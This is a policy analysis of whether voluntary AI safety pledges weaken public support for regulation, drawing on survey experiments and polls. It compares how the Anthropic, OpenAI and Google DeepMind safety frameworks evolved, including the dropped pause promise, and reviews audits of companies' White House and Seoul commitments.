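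A summary from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) gives the results as the chance that supporters of regulation would dominate. An industry-wide program with demanding promises cut that chance to 4%, and one with shallow promises cut it to 16%. People cared more about the share of the industry taking part than about what the companies were doing. The researchers concluded that industry-wide greenwashing, or exaggerating environmental efforts, "may be effective". If the same is true of AI, a weak accord signed by every leading developer could reduce demand for a law more than a strict framework at one company would.

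In *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) used a Swiss national referendum on how the country's companies behave abroad. About 60% of their representative sample of 1,564 people initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. This is compatible with the Stanford result, since a modest promise may be easier to believe than an ambitious one.

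Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested how accusing companies of greenwashing affects trust in their voluntary measures and support for regulation. In late 2019, he divided 2,112 Swiss adults into groups. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about voluntary efforts by retailers to reduce plastic packaging, or by car importers to sell cleaner cars. The rest read about the same efforts and then a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing. Participants who read the accusation rated their belief in the companies' measures 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who read the neutral text, but their support for a law did not differ significantly.

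The effects differed between political groups. People on the left, and people who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of government intervention after reading about the voluntary efforts, and the accusation did not raise their support above what it would have been had they read neither text. People on the right tended to become more supportive of regulation after reading the accusation. Kolcava treats these comparisons as exploratory. If the same pattern holds for AI, a pledge would most reduce support for regulation among people who were already worried, and exposing it as empty would at best restore their earlier level of support.

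*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against a large effect. It reports two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using real companies' pledges on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. In one, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. Some also learned that the company supported or opposed a bill requiring deposits on bottles. The pledges made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but they had no significant effect on support for the bill and did not make the company's stance on it more persuasive.

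For their other experiment, Kim and colleagues chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Opinion on this issue should have been easy to move, because Malhotra's team had found its largest effect there. Participants read material from Walmart and the environmental group Friends of the Earth about Walmart's voluntary efforts, along with arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared separate groups and by about 5 when they compared each person's own answers.

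Two opposing reactions may explain why the change was so small. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for a law. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the regulations, a belief associated with more support.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the Stanford test of a pledge by a whole industry. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a result of borderline statistical significance. Their Coca-Cola and Walmart experiments each concerned a single company, so those alone could not refute a claim about industry-wide pledges. The repeated test makes a large effect on ordinary voters doubtful, but it did not include activists or officials.

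### When a milder policy is available

Experiments on a carbon tax have produced much larger effects. The milder option was a nudge, a policy that steers people without forcing them. The government would automatically enroll households in green electricity plans, which they could leave. Participants imagined they were policymakers and decided whether to adopt a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Some could also adopt the nudge, or had to decide on it before the tax.

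| Participants and setting | Support for tax, considered alone or first | Support for tax, with nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people recruited online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people recruited online | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, with the tax's costs spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people, with the tax's costs spelled out | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people, nudge about retirement saving instead | 44% | 44% |
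| 321 alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The drops in the second and third rows could be due to chance. Still, the overall pattern is striking because participants who had both options could have adopted both. The retirement nudge had no effect, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Expertise did not prevent the effect either, as more than half of the alumni who took part said they had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

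In a further experiment, telling people how little the nudge would reduce emissions preserved support for the tax. Support was 70% when people considered the tax first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. It was 72% when the researchers explained the nudge's small effect beforehand, and the nudge remained about as popular as before. A safety pledge might therefore reduce support for a law less if its promoters say clearly how little it covers. METR gave a warning of this kind when it said it did not intend safety frameworks as a substitute for regulation, although few voters are likely to have read it.

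Participants in the nudge experiments were choosing between two government policies, whereas voters learn of a company's pledge after the company has made it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether an official would endorse a voluntary accord, pass a law, or do both than about how voters respond to pledges.

### Experiments on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people about AI companies' safety pledges, claims or audits changes their support for AI regulation. Researchers have tested some related questions.

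Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental impact. The positive account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI-enabled technology. This result may not apply to safety pledges, which are only partly good news about AI because they also imply that the company considers its product dangerous.

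In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries to test who they want to write the rules for AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each respondent compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in their aim (safety or innovation), who wrote them (government authorities or technology firms) and their reach (national or international). Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if government authorities rather than technology firms wrote it.

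Lundgren and Tallberg found no sign that these features altered one another's effects, so one can roughly add those effects together. On that basis, people would choose safety rules from technology firms over pro-innovation rules from a government. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred rules from a government, while Brazilians slightly preferred rules from the firms. A public that cares more about what rules aim to do than about who writes them might accept a convincing safety pledge. But the researchers presented every proposal as regulation, including those from firms, so the result does not show how people would react to a promise that a company can withdraw.

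### What polls can and cannot show

The preference for government looks much bigger when pollsters ask about it alone. In June 2026 an advocacy group polled American voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

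The wording of at least one of the poll's questions favored regulation. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% no regulation. The question described the standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the other option left all responsibility with users. Neither option described a company with a published safety framework.

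The poll also had a result similar to the carbon tax one. Support for banning local data centers was 57% when the alternative was to build them with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative included safety standards. The ban was worded the same way both times. The milder option reduced support for the ban, but it was itself a legal requirement, so the result doesn't show whether a voluntary pledge would do the same.

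Other pollsters have asked about trust and disclosure. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a February survey on confidence in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly" and in the government to regulate AI effectively. Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability. Support for a law may therefore change with trust in the government, whatever the companies promise. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey that asked 1,690 adults about "requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing". Leading developers already publish some of these results voluntarily, and respondents who don't know that cannot be comparing the law with the voluntary practice.

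All these polls took place after companies had made their pledges. A large majority for regulation could mean that the pledges had no effect, that they reduced an even larger majority, or that they increased support by advertising the danger. Repeating a poll does not isolate the effect of pledges, because other things change between polls. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports majorities for stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026, but between those dates companies revised their frameworks, California passed a law and models became more capable. Pledges might have lowered support while growing alarm raised it by the same amount.

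Comparing people who have heard of the pledges with people who haven't would not show whether pledges weaken support for regulation, because the two groups differ in other ways. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, and such people are also more likely to have heard of a safety framework. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found a link between trust in AI companies and opposition to stronger regulation, but it was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how risky people thought AI was. If pledges do reduce support for a law, they may do so mainly by making AI seem less dangerous.

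### From plastic and pesticides to AI

The effect may be stronger in AI. The Stanford researchers found that pledges worked best when a whole industry joined, and only a few companies build frontier models. When executives of six of them signed the September 2026 accord with President Trump, a voter could easily have taken them for the whole industry. The public also finds it harder to judge an AI safeguard than to count plastic bottles, so it may not notice uneven follow-through like that documented in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

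Outside audits could strengthen the effect further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polls in which Americans prefer independent expert evaluation to companies' self-assessments, and even to direct government testing. It also cites research showing that audits made companies' claims more credible in several industries. If the Swiss finding about credibility also holds for AI pledges, an audit would make a pledge reduce demand for a law more, while also making the pledge harder to break.

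Other differences suggest that AI pledges would weaken support for regulation less, or even increase it. People already know that plastic bottles become litter, so they learn of no new danger from Coca-Cola's pledge. Many people have never considered that a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon, and they may first hear of it from a safety framework. Paul Christiano's hope that frameworks would make serious precautions seem necessary depends on frameworks raising concern in this way. Voters may also have less reason to look for an alternative to AI regulation than to a carbon tax, which raises their own bills. When researchers told participants that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes, 73% supported the tax even after considering the nudge first.

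The effect on public opinion also depends on how many people hear of a pledge. Participants in an experiment have to read about it, but most voters will never open a safety framework. If hearing of a pledge lowered support for a law by five percentage points, and one voter in ten heard of it, national support would fall by half a point, which would barely change a majority of 78% to 8%. Officials and legislative staff are much more likely to know about the pledges, and their opinions count for more. If pledges forestall AI laws, they probably do so mostly by influencing these people. The results from the Stanford experiments and from policy school alumni are therefore more relevant to AI than those from ordinary voters, although neither involved a pledge about AI.

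### An experiment that would settle the point

A good experiment would separate the pledge from the news about danger that comes with it. Researchers could divide American voters at random into six groups, each with different reading:

- an unrelated text;
- an account of how a frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon;
- the same account, plus one company's promise to withhold such a model until its safeguards work;
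- the same account, plus the same promise from every leading developer;
- the industry-wide promise, with outside auditors checking it;
- the industry-wide promise, with news that one company has since loosened it.

All participants would then rate a specific bill, such as one that requires testing before release and lets a regulator block a dangerous model. Comparing people who read about the danger and a promise with people who read only about the danger would show how much the promise reassures. Comparing the first group with people who read the unrelated text would show the net effect of publicizing a pledge, which is closer to what happens in practice. The two comparisons could easily give opposite results, because a pledge might only partly calm the fears it raises. Support for the bill would then be lower than among people who read only about the danger, but higher than among people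 who read the unrelated text.

The researchers should also ask how acceptable participants find the companies' continued work, since a pledge might legitimize development without reducing support for the bill. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar measure, in which AI researchers and members of the public said how strongly they would support a company's AI project, with or without safeguards, if they believed the model had subjective experience. Offering to send a message to each participant's representative would test whether changed opinions lead to action, and a second survey a month later would show whether the changes last.

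To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups, researchers would need about 770 people in each, or roughly 4,600 across all six groups. Kim and colleagues found a change of that size, which was about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Detecting a 2-point difference would require about 1,730 people per group. Few surveys of officials could reach those numbers, but 200 officials per group would be enough to detect a difference of slightly under 0.3 standard deviations, about the nudge's average effect on support for the carbon tax.

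## What the safety frameworks require and how they have changed

The wording of a safety framework determines what a company has to do and what would count as breaking its commitments. Comparing successive versions also shows which promises a company withdrew, and when. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the longest records because they were the first three companies to adopt frameworks.

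### The three current texts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the newest version listed on the policy page Anthropic updated on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been at version 2 since April 2025, and OpenAI began rewriting it as its model Astra neared the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

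| | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical" levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas |
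| What must then happen | Keep up existing weapons safeguards, pursue published goals, report on the risks | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Acceptable risk before release; adequate security for model weights before further development |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Governance bodies inside Google |
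| How the company can relax it | The officer interprets the policy; the board amends it | Leadership rejects the advice or uses the clause on rivals | The company judges that lesser security is adequate |
| If rivals lack safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger measures it recommends to the industry | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must say so and stay above the rival | The company may count its own added risk as low |

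Anthropic and OpenAI set very different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for the pace of progress to double, plausibly because of AI, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. A doubled year would bring roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either an AI agent that is superhuman at research or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

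Anthropic's threshold should therefore come sooner, but OpenAI's has heavier consequences. OpenAI would have to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and use AI to search them for problems, test its models' alignment, and report on this work with at least one outside reviewer.

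In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic stated in the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the threshold concerns the pace of progress across models. But Anthropic must get a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that meets the threshold. The policy doesn't clearly cover a case where the company has met the threshold but none of its models has. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

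A numerical threshold also left room for doubt about whether the company had crossed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures for August, against a threshold of 2. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

OpenAI's halt requirement has the strictest wording in the three texts, but OpenAI also controls when the halt ends. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that Version 2 did not specify the safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. If OpenAI specified those safeguards quickly, it might barely have to stop. The safeguards would still have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI's own leadership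 decides whether they do.

Google DeepMind promises less about development. If a model reaches a capability level at which people could seriously misuse it, the company must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model. This requirement explicitly excludes internal use and further development. For models that could speed up AI research, it also covers high-risk internal use but still excludes further development. Further development does require adequate security for the model's weights, but the company can meet that condition by matching the security other developers give to similar models. Google DeepMind also says it may choose specific safeguards only once a model reaches one of these capability levels, which gives up much of what Karnofsky hoped to gain by deciding early.

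Its latest revision did tighten some rules. The company added the lower tracked levels and raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes both changes but calls the new governance section "thin" and finds little external accountability.

All three companies make the final decisions themselves. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and the resulting plans. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group, though a board committee oversees these decisions. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's reports see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release under the policy. At least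 200 Anthropic employees also see the full report, so quite a few people would notice if the public version were misleading.

Anthropic has little need for a formal waiver because the officer uses judgment in interpreting the policy, and the board can amend it as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *OpenAI's Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model's whole life in separate parts on research, internal deployment and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

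Precautions like these can start before anyone knows whether a model has crossed a threshold, and an embedded evaluator could check the last one by timing it. But OpenAI presents the document as an explanation of how it manages risk, and a company can change a practice more easily than a rule. In September, OpenAI had said it was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training.

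OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law, and its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to California's and the European Union's requirements. This separation may make a company more willing to write ambitious promises, because regulators are less likely to enforce them, but it may also make those promises easier to drop.

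### When a rival has no safeguards

All three companies worry that their restraint would achieve little if a rival released an equally dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a model without comparable ones. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The public acknowledgment would probably be embarrassing, which gives OpenAI some reason to avoid making the change. However, OpenAI's advisory group already considers the risk from other companies' models in ordinary release decisions, so rivals' models can influence those decisions without a separate announcement.

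Google DeepMind normally compares its model with other public models as part of its assessment. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. That may well be correct for a single release, but if several developers reason this way, each can cite the others' weak safeguards to justify its own.

Anthropic has reversed its starting point. Under the old policy, as GovAI explains, it began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals fell short. Now it begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them in certain situations:

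- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall safety, again delaying if necessary.
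- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

A promise to pause therefore remains, but it applies only in narrow circumstances. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find. The duty to match careful competitors also lapses if even one competitor is careless.

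Anthropic requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the report if an argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Where the company judges the industry's risk to be high, it must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Outsiders can use this to criticize the company if it cites the race as an excuse and does nothing to slow it.

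### The promise to pause, version by version

Anthropic used to describe its framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risk acceptable. The first version, from September 2023, allowed an exception in response to rivals' actions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

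Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It said it would then invest significantly in arguing for government action. Anthropic also replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, and lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in the change log that the update kept "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

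Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the security standard for its third level, ASL-3, which no longer had to stop insiders who were sophisticated or worked for a state. The standard had previously exempted only insiders who were both. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many users getting past a model's filters, which didn't require stealing the weights.

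The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which is the timing critics would expect.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework removed the promise to pause. The company now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It moved the stronger measures, including security against theft by states, to the recommendations and kept the safeguards it already had.

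Anthropic also dropped a lower threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" showing that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic judged, with some difficulty, that its newest model was below that threshold, and two weeks later it removed both the threshold and the requirement. In between, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, but after the change it didn't have to show that its analysis met a standard.

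In return, Anthropic promised three new forms of openness. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company calls "not hard commitments". Risk reports, due every three to six months, cover internal models as well as public ones and explain why the company thinks it should continue. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions.

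Later revisions have tightened some requirements and loosened others. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this added no commitment because any company can do so. Later that month, it gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it began requiring itself to say when it had redacted something, but it also stopped sharing the full reports with all regular staff and set a minimum of 200 recipients instead.

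The July version also clarified the threshold for automated research. If overall progress is steady or slowing, the threshold no longer counts as crossed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, and a steady pace isn't good evidence of it. However, AI could then do most of a company's research without crossing the threshold, because other sources of progress were declining.

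### Reasons for removing it

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and newer models had already overtaken the ones it tested. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few people.

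The second reason was that governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of safety had made little progress. The third was that Anthropic could not meet the higher requirements alone. It cited RAND, a research organization that grades the security of model weights. RAND had described its highest level as "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

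These reasons are stronger against an unconditional pause than against Anthropic's actual policy, which already allowed it to weaken its safeguards if rivals did. In GovAI's view, keeping the promise and invoking that exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, whether or not it was, while keeping the promise and pausing would have meant falling behind. GovAI preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and add other measures.

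Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote it, at first reacted rather negatively to the change. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead won't cause the same alarm. This worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

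GovAI also argues that if no company can realistically slow down alone, as Anthropic reasons, the solution is regulation. Anthropic's efforts to get stronger rules seemed to lag behind what that reasoning implied. The new transparency measures leave the company to set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact.

### Had Anthropic said it would be held to the promise?

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". Commenters recalled employees presenting the policy as an explicit commitment, while Karnofsky maintained that a unilateral pause had never been a core goal. GovAI argued that the exception had always made the promise conditional, but that many people took it as firm and Anthropic failed to correct them.

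The documents support the critics more than Karnofsky's account suggests. In 2023 Anthropic's Hubinger defended such frameworks in *RSPs are pauses done right*. The 2024 change log called the promise "our commitment". Even the introduction to the current policy says that the previous one committed Anthropic to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description is stronger than the previous policy itself, which included the exception in a footnote.

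Recruits and officials who knew only the main text would probably have been reassured by its apparently unconditional promise to pause, while the people deciding whether to train the next model could consult the exception in the footnote. A commitment can therefore legitimize development through its main promise even when an exception limits how much it restrains that development.

### Comparing frameworks by their contents

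METR's comparison of twelve frameworks records which elements each one contains. It used Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, so its count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development predates the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. An updated count might be the same, because Anthropic's policy still describes situations in which the company would delay development, and on a yes-or-no question those could count the same as the old promise.

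OpenAI's instruction to halt would get the same "yes", even though a model could trigger it regardless of what competitors were doing. Grading a clause's strength would require asking who can decide that it doesn't apply. In the three frameworks compared here, that is nearly always the company that wrote it.

### Strict promises dropped and vague ones kept

GovAI prefers an honest policy to one that a company won't follow, but that doesn't establish which would restrain the company more. In a hypothetical case, a company has a 10% chance of obeying a strict rule that requires a 12-month delay and a 90% chance of obeying a milder rule that requires a two-month delay. The expected delay is 1.2 months under the strict rule and 1.8 months under the milder one, so the milder rule restrains the company more.

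But a strict rule can achieve something before anyone has to obey its hardest clause. Anthropic and Karnofsky both credit the old policy with improving the company's weapons filters. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect nine months before it withdrew the promise to pause, and it now promises to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do. If Anthropic is right that the old policy led to the better filters, the promise had a lasting effect even though the company later dropped it.

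Outsiders also can't tell whether a company has kept a vague promise. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, anyone could compare the old and new versions of its framework and complain. If an argument for safety gradually became weaker, outsiders would have no single change to object to.

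But a modest promise can still be specific. One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was to find ways past its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty. The goal had a target date and a method of comparison, and Anthropic was only moderately confident of reaching it. GovAI suggests other specific promises, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Promises like these would place little burden on a company and be fairly easy to check.

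They would not stop a company from continuing to develop a dangerous model before its safeguards were ready. In that case, outside the narrow situations involving competitors, Anthropic now promises to analyze and disclose the risk and says it would "strongly consider" pausing. OpenAI still promises to halt development, but it has been rewriting the framework that contains this promise.

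## Audits of whether companies kept their promises

Several groups have checked whether AI companies kept their promises, each applying one list of questions to many companies. They have examined the companies' pledges to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, and graded safety practices more broadly. Nearly all the groups had to rely on what the companies publish about themselves.

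### The White House pledges

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories said they would follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Nobody withdrew the pledges when the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

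The pledges to the White House filled three pages and didn't define what would count as keeping them. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues therefore turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators for their paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025). The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

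A company earned a point only if its own public documents, available by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Help people identify AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
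| Societal risk research | Study harms such as bias, and empower safety teams | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Attack their own models to find dangers, with outside help | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Apply AI to problems such as disease, and educate the public | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find weaknesses | 34% |
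| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with four points (13%).

The top score in the table, for watermarking, is misleading because companies that make no audio or image models passed those indicators automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Weight security has two figures because Palantir gets no points in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Ten other companies scored zero on weight security. Some of them hardly develop models, so the promise made little sense for them, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. But at least one company had disclosed each of the three practices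 the researchers looked for, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

The researchers sometimes gave companies the benefit of the doubt. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation. The researchers were stricter about claims that didn't match the pledge. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program as proof that it rewarded outsiders for finding weaknesses, but it got no point because it hadn't specified that the program covered its AI systems.

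The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence. The researchers suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. This seems likely, since that group included the leading developers and the pledges concerned the most powerful models. If so, much of the first group's high score reflects existing practices and not an effect of signing.

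### The Seoul commitments

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to assign responsibility for following the framework, report publicly on how they were implementing it, and explain the role of outsiders in assessing the risks.

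More companies joined before the deadline, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records, and the total eventually reached twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each of them published:

- Nine original signatories had frameworks by about the deadline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon. Magic and Nvidia, which joined later, have also published theirs.
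- xAI had only a draft at the deadline. It issued a fuller version in August 2025, six months late.
- IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.
- 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that qualified.

Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

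Publishing a framework is a low standard. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories on the content of what they had published. It found that ten had failed to meet every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. By METR's list, ten of the sixteen have published a framework, counting xAI. The two counts differ because some companies, including Meta and xAI, published documents that the Midas Project considered incomplete.

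Neither count shows whether later revisions broke the Seoul promise. The promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the threshold makes no exception for careless rivals, while the current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all take rivals into account in some way. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the Seoul text allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly. Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite at length, so it arguably complied with the Seoul text even though it withdrew the restraint that readers of that text would have expected.

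### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had a framework and had earned the White House study's point for reporting safety evaluations. In March 2025, three months after that study stopped collecting evidence, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model. It published a short card about three weeks later, but outside experts complained that the card lacked important details. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honoring them.

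The Seoul text requires "public transparency" about how a company implements its commitments, but it doesn't set a deadline for reporting on a new model. It lets companies withhold commercially sensitive information if revealing it would do harm disproportionate to the public benefit, and it asks them to explain how governments and others are involved in assessing risks "if at all". Google could plausibly claim to have met these terms. The parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of the terms, since a safety report is most useful before many people start using a model. If experimental releases don't need a report, a company can postpone one by calling its release experimental.

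### The AI Safety Index

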